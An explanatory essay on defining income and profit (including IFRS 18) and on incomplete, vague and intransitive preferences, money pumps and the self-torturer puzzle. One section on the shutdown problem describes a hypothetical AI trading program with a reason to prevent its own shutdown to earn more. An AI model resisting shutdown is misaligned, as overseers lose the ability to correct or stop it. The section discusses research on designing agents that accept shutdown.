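| The quantity of goods she can buy each year | $31 |

If she spends $100, she will have $1,000 left, but next year it will earn only $50. If she spends $52, the remaining $1,048 will earn $52 a year at 5 per cent. To keep up with rising prices as well, she has to save more and spend only $31 now. All three figures depend on what she expects to happen to interest rates and prices, so someone with the same savings but different expectations would have a different income. Hicks presented the definitions as successive approximations to an ideal, and then wrote of the ideal's "ultimate unintelligibility".

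Firms have a similar problem with anything that lasts longer than a year. Suppose a truck costs $60,000, brings in $40,000 a year after running costs, and is worthless after three years. If the accountant charges a third of the price to each year, the profit is $20,000 a year. If the accountant charges $30,000, then $20,000, then $10,000, because new trucks lose value fastest, the profits are $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000. The total is $60,000 either way. Van Mourik and Katsuo (2017), in *Articulation, profit or loss and OCI in the IASB Conceptual Framework*, cite the accounting scholar Shyam Sunder, who called this the "law of conservation of income". Unless they affect cash, for instance through taxes, accounting methods move income between periods without changing the total over the firm's life. A manager who has to maximise this year's profit could therefore raise it by changing the method,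 and the owners would gain nothing. Economists would also subtract the opportunity cost of the owners' money from profit.

Van Mourik and Katsuo describe a deeper disagreement about gains that a firm has not yet turned into cash. If a firm's land rises in value by $50,000, one concept of profit includes the gain immediately and another excludes it until the land is sold. They criticised the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) for mixing the two concepts in a 2015 draft of its basic principles, which didn't define profit. In *Hicksian income in the conceptual framework* (2010), Bromwich, Macve and Sunder accused the IASB and its American counterpart of basing their work on a definition from Hicks that they had misquoted and misunderstood.

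In 1979 the accounting scholars William Beaver and Joel Demski asked under what conditions income is well defined. Their answer was that it is if markets are *complete*, so that people can trade claims to money in every possible future state of the world, and *perfect*, so that everyone can trade at the same prices without fees. Suppose demand next year will be either strong or weak. A claim to $1 if demand is strong costs 50 cents today, and a claim to $1 if demand is weak costs 40 cents. A plan that will bring the firm $200,000 if demand is strong and $50,000 if it is weak is then worth

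0.5 × $200,000 + 0.4 × $50,000 = $120,000.

That figure is the same for cautious and adventurous owners, because anyone can buy or sell the same pattern of payments for $120,000. The firm's income in any year is what it pays its owners plus the change in its market value. But in such a world nobody would need an accountant to calculate that income, because market prices would already contain the information.

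Real markets are neither complete nor perfect. Nobody sells claims on the demand for one firm's machinery, so two owners may value the same plan differently. Beaver and Demski concluded that there may then be no measure of income that ranks a firm's plans the way all its owners would. They suggested treating reported income as an inexpensive, imprecise way to share information about a firm. On that view, an accountant can still choose the more informative of two methods, but shouldn't expect to find the firm's true income.

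### What accounting rules can settle

Companies have used this freedom even for familiar measures. *Operating profit* is, roughly, what a company earns from its business before interest and tax. An analysis accompanying the IASB's *IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements* (2024) covered 100 large listed companies in 26 jurisdictions, using accounts from 2021 and 2022. Sixty-one of them reported operating profit or something with a similar name, and they calculated it in at least nine different ways. In an earlier IASB sample, which Henry and Yang mention, 63 of 100 companies reported such a measure, again with at least nine definitions.

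Companies differed in how they treated their share of the profits of businesses they partly owned. Of the companies that reported both this share and an operating profit or similar figure, 26 per cent included the share in that figure and the rest added it further down. An imaginary company in the IASB's examples has an operating profit of 57,000 and a 5,300 share in the profits of other businesses, so including the share would raise its operating profit by 9 per cent. Companies also differed on whether to include interest on their pension obligations and the effects of changes in exchange rates in operating profit.

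IFRS 18 will replace these private definitions for financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2027. According to Insurance Journal (2024), about 50,000 companies in 147 countries use the IASB's rules, though American companies follow different ones. The European Union adopted the standard in February 2026 and kept the starting date (XBRL International, *EU officially adopts IFRS 18*, 2026).

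Companies will have to sort all income and expenses into five categories: operating, investing, financing, income taxes and discontinued operations. They must then report operating profit, the total of the operating category. Anything that doesn't belong in another category counts as operating, even if unusual or unlikely to recur. Profits from partly owned businesses generally go under investing. Most companies must also report profit before financing and income taxes, which adds the investing category to operating profit. Banks, insurers and property companies follow modified rules, since lending or investing is their main business.

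The standard still allows managers to report their own measures. In the IASB's example, the managers think that 57,000 gives a misleading picture of the year. They add back 6,100 for assets that lost value and 3,800 for the cost of reorganising the business, subtract 1,800 for gains on selling property and equipment, and report an "adjusted operating profit" of 65,100. A note to the accounts must explain why they use this measure and show each step from one figure to the other. In many countries, auditors will have to check the note.

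The IASB also considered defining EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), one of the most popular measures among companies, but decided against it because investors didn't agree on what EBITDA was supposed to represent. So the board could settle what "operating profit" means by defining it, but not which measure best captures a company's success. In its reasons for the standard, the IASB says that nobody assesses a company's performance by a single measure.

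BDO's *The clock is ticking* (2026) points out that the new standard changes how companies present their results, not how they recognise or measure income and expenses. So the owner of the $60,000 truck will have as much choice as before about how to spread its cost over three years.

A more clearly defined measure of profit can still be a poor target. Forvis Mazars' *IFRS 18* explains that a company may have to report income from an investment under investing but some of the costs of managing it under operating. Suppose a manufacturer could let a spare building for $100,000 a year and would pay $20,000 to manage it. If the rent counts as investing income and the $20,000 as an operating expense, letting the building makes the company $80,000 better off but reduces its operating profit by $20,000. A manager whose bonus depends on operating profit would do better to leave the building empty.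 EY's *A closer look at IFRS 18* (2026) advises that some companies will need to revise pay policies and loan agreements that depend on the old profit figures.

In June, a few months before the new definitions were due to take effect, Forvis Mazars' *Beyond the GAAP* (2026) reported that many issues remained unresolved and that the committee that interprets the standards had issued seven provisional decisions for comment.

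### Shareholders who want different things

If markets were complete and perfect, shareholders who cared only about money would all want a firm to maximise its market value. Suppose a firm can either expand its main business or diversify into repairs. Expanding would bring a profit of $200,000 if demand is strong and $50,000 if it is weak. Diversifying would bring $120,000 if demand is strong and $130,000 if it is weak. If strong and weak demand are equally likely, both plans have an average profit of $125,000, so a manager can't use average profit to choose between them.

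One shareholder, Anna, values $1 received when demand is strong at 50 cents and $1 received when demand is weak at 40 cents. Another, Ben, also owns a shop that does badly when demand is weak, so he especially wants money then. He values $1 at 30 cents when demand is strong and 60 cents when it is weak.

| Plan | Strong demand | Weak demand | Value to Anna | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand | $200,000 | $50,000 | **$120,000** | $90,000 |
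| Diversify | $120,000 | $130,000 | $112,000 | **$114,000** |

If people can't trade claims that depend on demand, Anna wants the firm to expand and Ben wants it to diversify, and neither is mistaken. But if they can trade the claims at 50 and 40 cents, Ben should want expansion too. Suppose for simplicity that he owns the whole firm. After it expands, he can sell claims that pay $80,000 if demand is strong. This brings him $40,000, which he can spend on claims that pay $100,000 if demand is weak. He then has $120,000 if demand is strong and $150,000 if it is weak, which is better than diversifying. A shareholder with a tenth of the firm can do the same on a tenth of the scale.

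Markets don't have to be complete for shareholders to agree. Steinar Ekern and Robert Wilson showed in 1974 that it can be enough if investors can combine existing securities to reproduce the returns of any plan the firm is considering. Ben wouldn't need claims on demand if he could get the same effect by trading shares in other companies. How often such conditions hold is still unsettled, and Michael Zierhut and Chiaki Hara surveyed work on the question in *Shareholder Unanimity* (2025).

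Shareholders may also disagree because of what else they own. Suppose a price cut would add $2 million to a firm's profit by taking customers from a rival, whose profit would fall by $3 million. A shareholder with 10 per cent of the firm and no other shares would gain $200,000, but one with 10 per cent of both companies would lose $100,000 and so would prefer the firm to make less profit.

A different kind of disagreement concerns shareholders who care about more than money. Friedman argued in 1970 that a company should concentrate on making money within the rules and let its owners spend their share on whatever causes they like. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales replied in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) that this works only if the owners can undo the harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. In their example, a shop sells high-capacity gun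 magazines, and shareholders worried about mass shootings may achieve more if it stops selling them than if they spend the profits on campaigns for gun control.

Whether Friedman's advice works depends on the cost of undoing the harm. Suppose a factory can earn an extra $1 million by dumping waste in a river, and its shareholders would together give up $2 million to keep the river clean. If cleaning the river afterwards costs $5 million, they won't pay for it. They will have gained $1 million and lost a clean river worth $2 million to them, so they would have been better off with a lower profit. If cleaning costs only $600,000, the factory can dump the waste and the shareholders can pay for the cleaning and keep $400,000. Friedman's advice then works, if they can agree to share the bill.

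Hart and Zingales proposed that companies put such questions to a vote of their shareholders. They later worked with Eleonora Broccardo to compare voting with selling shares and boycotting products. In their 2022 model, if most investors are socially responsible, voting leads companies to the best choice for society, while selling and boycotting do not. If most investors are selfish, selling and boycotting work better than voting, though none of the three usually gives the best result.

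When there are two policies to choose from, a shareholder vote can answer Jensen's objection that managers with several masters have no way to settle conflicts. With three or more, majority voting can produce circular preferences, just as ranking options by a majority of goals can. If the options are to dump the waste, treat it or close the factory, one majority of shareholders may prefer dumping to treatment, another treatment to closure, and a third closure to dumping. The managers' instructions will then depend on the order in which the company holds the votes.

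## Options that the goals leave unranked

When a person's goals favour different options, neither may seem better to her, even after careful thought. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Suppose law would give her more security and music would give her more enjoyment, and she has no rate at which she would trade one for the other.

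It is tempting to say that the two careers must then be equally good for her. The *small-improvement argument* tries to rule this out:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career would be slightly better if it paid another $1,000 a year.
3. Even with the extra $1,000, it would not be better than the musical career.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. The improved legal career would then be better than the musical one, which contradicts step 3.

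So the legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one, and the two are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) traces the argument to the 1950s, when R. Duncan Luce credited a version of it about preferences to Howard Raiffa. An agent whose preferences fit the first three steps neither prefers one of the original careers to the other nor is indifferent between them, so her preference ordering is incomplete.

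One objection is that she may not know which career is better. Donald Regan holds that of any two things, described in enough detail, either one is better or they are exactly equal in value. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, answers with the example of someone comparing the taste of a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. The taster might judge that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original tea but not better than the coffee. She does not seem to be missing any fact about her own tastes.

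People are more likely to be wrong about careers than about drinks, so Chang also gives a more general argument. She imagines raising the lawyer's salary a dollar at a time, from a level at which music is clearly better to one at which law is clearly better. If a single dollar can't turn the worse career into the better one, there must be a salary in between at which neither is better. The careers can't be exactly equal at that salary, because then 50 cents more would make law better and 50 cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar would turn the worse career into the better one.

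This argument depends on the intuition that a dollar can't decide which option is better, but for some agents it can. If McKean's managers value avoiding a day's delay at exactly $30, they should pay $29.50 to avoid it but not $30.50. The intuition is plausible only for agents without an exact trade-off rate, and Regan could reply that the right rate exists even if nobody can find it.

### Incomparable, on a par or vague

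Philosophers who accept the small-improvement argument disagree about what it shows. Raz concluded that the careers are *incomparable*. In his view, it is false that either is better or that they are equally good, and they compare in no other way. He thought she may choose either, because neither is worse.

Chang agrees that those three relations fail to hold, but thinks that two things can be comparable through a fourth relation, which she calls being *on a par*. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. She considers a series of sculptors from Michelangelo down to a very bad one, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is more creative than the very bad sculptor, so they are comparable. Chang holds that a small change in one respect can't make two such different artists incomparable if they were comparable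 before. If so, Mozart is comparable with each sculptor back up the series, including Michelangelo.

Critics have questioned this argument, which resembles the reasoning that since losing one hair never makes anyone bald, no man is bald. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't explain what it means for two options to be on a par. Wlodek Rabinowicz proposes that one career is better than another if reason requires preferring it, and that the two are on a par if reason permits preferring either. Two sensible people with the same opportunities could then choose differently without either making a mistake.

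John Broome thinks that such cases are vague. Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, holds one option fixed and varies the other. Suppose law is clearly better than music if it pays more than $150,000 a year, and music is clearly better if law pays less than $90,000. According to Raz and Chang, at salaries in between it is false that law is better and false that music is better. Broome argues against this as follows:

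1. At the top of the middle range, "law is better" changes from false to true. This boundary is either sharp or blurred.
2. Suppose it is blurred. Then at some salaries it is false that music is better, but neither true nor false that law is better.
3. If it is false that B is better than A, but not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. Broome calls this the *collapsing principle*.
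4. So at those salaries law is better after all, which contradicts step 2.
5. The boundary must therefore be sharp, and at some exact salary a tiny rise makes "law is better" change from false to true. Nobody could detect such a point, and Broome doesn't believe there is one.

He concludes that throughout the middle range both statements are neither true nor false. His view still has a sharp boundary between salaries at which "law is better" is true and salaries at which it is neither true nor false. He admits this is hard to believe, but thinks the alternative is worse.

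Broome defends the collapsing principle with an example about Canberra, which names its suburbs after great Australians. Suppose Exe and Wye are the candidates for the next suburb, and it is false that Wye was greater than Exe, but not false that Exe was greater than Wye. Whoever names the suburb should obviously choose Exe, and Broome thinks this could be obvious only if Exe was greater.

The main objection is a counterexample in Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*. Elson prefers holidays in any large country to holidays in any country that isn't large, and size makes no other difference to him. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better than France, but it is not false that France is better than Ireland. The collapsing principle therefore implies that France is better than Ireland, which is true only if France is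 large. The same reasoning implies that China is better than France, which is true only if France is not large, so the principle leads to a contradiction.

Broome later accepted the counterexample in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*. He calls Elson's preference "highly contrived" and thinks the principle may still hold in common cases, but he now relies more on the intuition that the middle range has degrees. A legal career at $140,000 seems to have a stronger claim against music than one at $100,000. Vagueness can explain this, because more of the acceptable ways to make "better" precise rank law above music at the higher salary. If "law is better" were plainly false at both salaries, the stronger claim would be harder to explain. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive, since a defender of incomparability might explain the degrees another way.

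Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, objects that people can settle a vague case by decree, but not a hard choice. A theatre that offers a discount to "young" people can settle every borderline case by setting the limit at 26. But someone who simply declares that the legal career is better still has to decide how to spend her life. The objection counts against treating a hard choice as a question about words. It is less clear that it defeats Broome, who insists that vagueness about which option is better can matter a great deal.

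### Choosing without a complete ordering

The aspiring lawyer or clarinettist must choose a career no matter which reading is correct. She can take either, because both are maximal in Sen's sense (no other option beats them), though neither is best. When there are finitely many options and no circular preferences, at least one option is maximal, even if none is best. An agent can find a maximal option by starting with any option and repeatedly moving to a better one. It can't return to an earlier option, so it must eventually reach one that nothing beats.

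Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, gives the example of Ashraf, who opposes a terrorist group in West Asia. The group has threatened to destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and to kill a thousand people somewhere else. Ashraf can prevent only one of these attacks. Sen thinks Ashraf may be unable to rank them even after reasoning as far as he can. He could still judge that destroying all of Syria would be worse than destroying Nineveh, so much of his ordering is in place.

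Sen calls a gap in a ranking *tentative* if more information or thought might close it, and *assertive* if it survives full reflection. His example of a tentative gap is Buridan's ass, which starved because it couldn't tell which of two haystacks was better. One stack was probably larger, but eating from either was better than starving. An agent with a tentative gap may have reason to postpone a choice and investigate further if waiting does little harm, but waiting wouldn't help if the gap is assertive.

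Economists represent incomplete preferences with several utility functions instead of one. Suppose the first function below gives a high weight to security and the second gives a high weight to enjoyment. Teaching music is a compromise between the two.

| Career | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Law with an extra $1,000 | 80 | 40 |
| Law | 70 | 30 |
| Clarinet | 50 | 60 |
| Teaching music | 60 | 45 |

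One career is at least as good as another if *both* functions give it at least as high a number. So, as in the small-improvement argument, the improved legal career is better than the original, but neither version ranks above or below the clarinet career.

In 1962 Robert Aumann showed that expected utility theory could do without completeness. He used a single function that gives a higher number to whatever the agent prefers. But a single function also ranks pairs that the agent leaves unranked. The first function alone, for instance, puts law above the clarinet. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok avoided this in 2004 by using a set of functions. They proved that, under conditions much like von Neumann and Morgenstern's but without completeness, one gamble is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. *Expected multi-utility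 representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) explains that one can think of this as unanimous agreement among a family of complete orderings. In some economic applications, the decision-maker really is a group of agents, each with a utility function.

The set of functions also allows a stricter rule than Sen's. The philosopher Isaac Levi permits only options that are best by at least one of the relevant considerations. With the improved legal career, the clarinet and teaching available, all three are maximal, since no option beats another on both functions. Levi's rule would exclude teaching, because it isn't the best option on either function. Whether that is an improvement is debatable, since someone who can't decide between security and enjoyment might sensibly want some of each.

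Vague preferences have a similar structure to incomplete ones. Each acceptable way to make "better" precise may give a complete ordering, and one career is definitely better than another if it ranks higher in all of them. Unlike an agent with incomplete preferences, an agent with vague ones still either prefers one of two unranked careers or is indifferent between them, although no fact settles which.

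Johan Gustafsson argues in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* that this difference matters to the standard argument for transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but does not prefer A to C. If preferences can be incomplete, she may leave A and C unranked. Someone could induce her to trade C for B and then B for A, but no preference would require her to trade A for C. If preferences must be complete, she must consider C at least as good as A, which completes the cycle and allows the money pump to work.

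### Trading down through an unranked option

The money pump against incomplete preferences doesn't need a circle. Call the original legal career A, the improved one A⁺ and the musical career B. The agent prefers A⁺ to A and ranks neither of them against B. Then:

1. The agent has A⁺, and someone offers to swap it for B. She doesn't prefer A⁺ to B, so she may accept.
2. Someone now offers to swap B for A. She doesn't prefer B to A, so she may accept again.
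3. She ends up with A, although she could have kept A⁺, which she prefers.

Each time she repeats this with a fresh $1,000 at stake, she loses another $1,000. But unlike the managers with circular preferences, she can refuse any of these swaps without going against her preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson still finds the money-pump argument for completeness compelling. On this approach, an agent's preferences are faulty if she can follow them at every step and still choose a sure loss.

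Broome discusses the same problem with an example from Jean-Paul Sartre. In wartime France, a student must either stay with his mother, who needs him, or try to join the Free French in Britain. Suppose he could leave today by a fairly safe route but chooses to stay. Tomorrow only a more dangerous route is open, and he decides to leave. He ends up taking the dangerous route when he could have taken the safe one.

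If staying is incomparable with leaving by either route, both of the student's choices seem permissible. Broome thinks vagueness explains the case better. However "better" is made precise, either the safe route is better than staying, so the student was wrong to turn it down, or staying is at least as good as the safe route. In the second case staying is better than the dangerous route, so he was wrong to take that route later. It is therefore definitely true that he chose wrongly once, although there may be no fact about when. This argument assumes that each way of making "better" precise ranks all three options, which a defender of incomparability need not accept.

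The agent can also avoid the loss by remembering what she has turned down. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that the money pump for completeness needs an assumption that is likely false. An agent could follow a rule: never choose an option she considers worse than one she has turned down. She can still swap A⁺ for B, but because she has then turned down A⁺, she must refuse A and keep B. If her preferences are transitive and she has followed the rule from the start, she always has a permissible choice as long as she can keep what she has.

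One objection to the rule is that it makes her choice depend on the past. Suppose a second agent with the same preferences also has B but has never been offered A⁺. Under the rule, the second agent is allowed to swap B for A but the first is not, even though they now face the same options with the same consequences. Many decision theorists think a choice should depend only on what the agent can still bring about. Thornley's reply is best understood as a challenge to that principle. An agent can lose money by ignoring her past choices, which gives her a practical reason to keep track of them.

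A more damaging objection is that the rule can make an earlier mistake worse. Broome considers a case in which both routes to Britain are definitely better than staying. If the student turns down the safe route, he should still take the dangerous one the next day. The rule forbids this because the dangerous route is worse than the safe one, so he stays at home, which is the worst of the three outcomes. The rule therefore needs an exception for cases in which refusing an option would leave the agent with something worse. Broome also thinks that a previous choice between unranked options need not constrain the next one, so a student who comes to regret staying may reasonably leave by the dangerous route even when the careers of soldier and son remain unranked.

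The rule fills a gap in the agent's preferences only after she has made a choice, and how it fills the gap depends on which offer came first. After turning down A⁺, she acts as though she prefers B to A. If she had instead started with an improved version of B and swapped it for A, she would have had to refuse the original B, and so would have acted as though she preferred A to B. No single ordering of the careers accounts for her behaviour in both cases, so following the rule does not amount to completing her preferences.

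A simpler reason not to keep switching between two careers is that success in a career takes continued commitment, so someone who keeps changing gets little of what made either one worth choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this point to Nien-hê Hsieh. It doesn't apply to options that an agent can trade at no cost, such as shares.

### Unranked prizes and a small bonus

Uncertainty causes a different problem. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) asks how an agent should choose between gambles on prizes that she can't rank. In a version with the two careers, someone seals a legal job offer in one envelope and an orchestra's offer in another, tosses a coin to decide which goes on the left, and adds $1,000 a year to the offer on the left.

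| Coin | Left envelope | Right envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Law with an extra $1,000 | Clarinet |
| Tails | Clarinet with an extra $1,000 | Law |

The case for taking the left envelope is simple. Both envelopes have an even chance of holding either career, and only the left one comes with extra money. Suppose the $1,000 adds 10 to the value of the clarinet career on both utility functions, as it does to the value of law. The expected utilities are then:

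- On the first function, left is worth ½ × 80 + ½ × 60 = 70 and right is worth ½ × 50 + ½ × 70 = 60.
- On the second function, left is worth ½ × 40 + ½ × 70 = 55 and right is worth ½ × 60 + ½ × 30 = 45.

The functions agree, so by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's test the left envelope is better.

But if the agent knew how the coin had landed, she would have no preference between the envelopes. After heads she would compare the improved legal career with the clarinet, and after tails the improved clarinet career with law, and $1,000 isn't enough to settle either comparison. She therefore knows in advance that once she opened the envelopes, she would have no reason to insist on the left-hand one. Some philosophers conclude that she may take the right-hand one.

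Hare's title gives his answer, and the numbers help to show why it is reasonable. After heads, the first function favours left by 30 and the second favours right by 20. After tails, the first favours right by 10 and the second favours left by 40. She would lack a preference in both cases, but she would not be indifferent, because the functions disagree. The functions swap sides between heads and tails, so the disagreements cancel out when she averages over the coin, and both functions favour left by 10.

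The other side still has a plausible principle, that an agent shouldn't feel bound by a preference she knows she would lose if she learned more. Ryan Doody shows in *Hard Choices Made Harder* that no decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences can satisfy all of a small set of individually plausible conditions, so anyone who allows such preferences has to give up at least one attractive principle about choice under uncertainty.

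### Whether gaps last

Some AI researchers want to leave gaps in an agent's preferences on purpose, to try to solve the *shutdown problem*. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes this as the problem of designing an agent that people can safely turn off, that neither blocks nor triggers its own shutdown, and that otherwise pursues its goals effectively.

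Thornley has proposed that such an agent should have no preference between outcomes in which it shuts down at different times, though it may rank outcomes with the same shutdown time. Consider a trading program that could shut down today after earning $100 or tomorrow after earning $300. If it only wants money, it has a reason to prevent today's shutdown. If its designers made it indifferent between the two outcomes, a further $10 tomorrow would again give it a reason to delay. If the program instead has a preferential gap between them, the extra $10 makes no difference, just as an extra $1,000 didn't settle the choice of career. If interfering with the shutdown button costs money, doing so leaves the program with less than it could have had at each shutdown time.

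This works only if the agent's preferences stay incomplete. *Why Not Subagents* treats an agent with incomplete preferences as two *subagents*, each with its own utility function and a veto over every trade. In its example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new topping. The post argues that such subagents could do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes.

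Suppose the next offer is equally likely to give John 3 units of utility and take 1 from David, or to give David 3 and take 1 from John. If each can veto an offer, they refuse both and gain nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each expects to gain ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1. After the agreement, the pair acts as though it had a trade-off rate between John's utility and David's, which fills part of the gap in its preferences. The reasoning is the same as in Hare's puzzle, where the left envelope has the higher expected utility on both functions before anyone knows how the coin landed.

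The argument shows that an agent can have a reason to fill gaps in its preferences, but not that it must fill all of them. For example, two subagents facing a single choice between law and music may have nothing to trade if no later offers follow. But filling only some gaps could still matter for Thornley's proposal. If the trading program adopted a trade-off rate between outcomes with different shutdown times, it could acquire the preference about shutdown that its designers were trying to avoid. The money pump is a weaker reason to fill gaps, since the program can avoid it by keeping track of what it has turned down.

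Researchers also disagree about whether artificial agents need such gaps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues that they do. It models a program whose goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, which it receives along with an instruction about shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) instead questions the problem's assumption that an agent is indifferent to whether it has tried to interfere with its shutdown button. An agent that cares about respecting people's preferences is unlikely to be indifferent to disobeying people. It should also take an order to shut down as evidence that continuing could be disastrous. If designers can make agents care in this way, the agents may accept shutdown even if their preferences are complete.

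## Vague goals pursued in many small steps

Choosing a career is one large decision, but many goals depend on hundreds of small ones. If such a goal is vague, an agent can apparently fail to achieve it without making a bad choice at any point. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, use the example of writing a book. Suppose a woman wants to write a good book in about two years, working in the evenings. Both "good" and "about two years" have borderline cases. Five things are true of her:

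- She has to work on many evenings to finish the book.
- No single evening off would prevent her from finishing it.
- On many evenings she would rather do something else, because that evening's work is so unlikely to matter.
- If she took all of those evenings off, she would not finish.
- She would rather work every evening than not write the book at all.

Each evening off looks reasonable, but together they cost her something she wanted more than all the free time.

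*Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) objects that it would be strange for a writer to aim at some vague level of sufficiency. On this view, her goal is graded, so a better book is preferable to a worse one, and each evening's work can make a small difference. Suppose 500 evenings would produce a book worth 5,000 units of utility to her, and an evening off is worth 4. An evening's work is then worth 10 on average, so taking every evening off would be a mistake. This account works well for the book's quality but less well for finishing it, because half a book may be worth nothing, in which case the book's value doesn't divide evenly among the evenings.

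### The self-torturer

The best-known case of this kind comes from a 1990 paper by the American philosopher Warren Quinn, reprinted as *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994). A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the current rises so little between one setting and the next that he can't feel the difference. The terms are as follows:

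1. At the start of each week he may try out different settings and compare them. The dial then returns to its previous position.
2. He may then either leave the dial where it is or move it up one setting. He can never move it down.
3. Each time he moves it up, he receives $10,000.

Every week he seems to have the same good reason to go on, since he gets $10,000 and feels no worse. But settings that are far apart do feel different. By setting 1,000 he would have $10 million and be in so much pain that he would gladly give it all up to return to 0. Quinn thought most people are like this man in some way. For example, they like to eat but also care about their appearance.

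His preferences are intransitive. He prefers setting 1 with its payment to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to 1,000. Transitivity would require him to prefer setting 1,000 to setting 0, but he prefers 0. McKean's managers formed a circle of preferences by ignoring most of their goals in each comparison, whereas the self-torturer seems to consider both of his goals every time. Neighbouring settings feel the same and the higher one brings more money, so it is hard to say which of his thousand weekly preferences is mistaken.

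### Whether each step is harmless

Standard decision theory requires transitive preferences, so its defenders have to find a mistake somewhere, perhaps in the claim that neighbouring settings feel the same. Suppose 40 is the lowest setting the man can tell apart from 0. Side by side, 39 and 40 feel the same to him, but he can distinguish them by comparing each with 0, because only 40 feels different from it. Quinn wanted a case in which even this indirect method would fail, but Tenenbaum and Raffman show there can't be one. If the method always failed, 0 would feel the same as 1, and therefore the same as 2, and so on up to 1,000.

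Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy used a related idea in 1997. Suppose the man tries the settings in different orders and describes each with a phrase like "slightly painful" or "moderately painful". His descriptions of the lowest and highest settings will differ, so how often he uses each phrase must change somewhere in between. He might call one setting moderately painful 3.7 per cent of the time and the next one 4 per cent. Arntzenius and McCarthy argue that he should treat this as evidence that the second setting hurts more. Each further payment also matters less to him as he gets richer, so eventually he should refuse.

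Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the self-torturer may care only about how he feels now, not about how he would describe a setting on other occasions. They also think the puzzle remains if each step hurts very slightly more, because a large payment still seems to outweigh a slight increase in pain. Finally, they say he might regret the whole series before reaching any step worth refusing. This last reply fails if he has a utility function, because his utility can't fall below its starting level unless some step lowers it. They therefore need the stronger claim that no utility function represents what he wants.

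Their smoking example supports that claim better. Suppose each cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a fatal cancer. If the cancer is as bad as losing the pleasure of 50,000 cigarettes, the expected harm of each cigarette is half its pleasure, so a smoker who maximises expected utility should never quit. If the cancer is as bad as losing the pleasure of 200,000, the expected harm is twice the pleasure, so she should never start. Unless the expected harm exactly equals the pleasure, she can't be right to smoke a few hundred cigarettes and then stop. Tenenbaum and Raffman think somebody could rationally do this. A defender of the standard theory could answer that if the risk was worth taking yesterday, and nothing has changed, it is worth taking today.

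Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore suggested in 2006 that people misjudge the self-torturer's steps because they rely on mental shortcuts. The transport managers who ignored differences of less than five hours made a similar mistake. Tenenbaum and Raffman respond that people usually correct such errors once they see that their preferences are circular. In the self-torturer's case, people see this and still don't know which preference to change.

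### Choosing a stopping point in advance

Quinn accepted the man's preferences as they are. His solution was for the man to decide where to stop before he starts, and then keep to that decision. If he plans to stop at 25, he will still prefer 26 when he gets there, and he must refuse it anyway.

The philosopher Michael Bratman tried to explain why. If the man abandons his plan at 25, he has little reason to expect that he will keep to any later one, so he can expect to go all the way to 1,000 and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that a rational person could plan to stop at 25, go on to 26 and stop there. He would have more money and couldn't tell his pain from the pain at 25, so it is hard to see what he did wrong. They raise the same objection to Duncan MacIntosh's proposal that the man pick a stopping point at random from a clearly safe range.

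The objection shows that no particular stopping point is required, but a plan can still be useful. Bratman's prediction is true of some people, and someone who has already broken one resolution to stop has evidence about how he will treat the next. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, judges the man's choices by the plans he could reasonably have adopted at the start, whether or not he adopted one. By that standard, it could be reasonable for him to stop at either 25 or 26 but unreasonable to go on to 1,000.

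Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, points out that trying a setting for a moment doesn't tell the man what it is like to live with that pain, or how he would weigh it against so much money. An early plan is therefore partly a guess, and the man should be able to change it as he learns more. Budolfson thinks Bratman's view can allow this, since a change based on new information needn't lead to regret.

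### Rational at every moment but not overall

Tenenbaum and Raffman call a goal like writing the book a *vague project*, meaning one that depends on a pattern of many actions and has no definite point of completion. They hold that such a goal gives the agent one requirement and many permissions. The writer must do enough over the whole period to produce an acceptable book. On any given evening she may work on it, even if she would rather do something else, but she does not have to.

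They contrast this with buying milk on the way home past seven shops. Nobody has to stop at any particular one of the first six, but a person who has passed them all must stop at the seventh. The writer never faces an evening like the seventh shop, because the book never depends on any single evening. The permissions also have limits. She may not keep typing while someone she loves is trapped in a burning building.

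The self-torturer has two vague projects: living relatively free of pain and having enough money. He may refuse an offer for the sake of the first, but refusing every offer would be incompatible with the second. He is rational if he achieves both to an acceptable degree. He doesn't need a rule that identifies the exact setting at which to stop, just as people don't need one to stop browsing the web in time to finish a memo.

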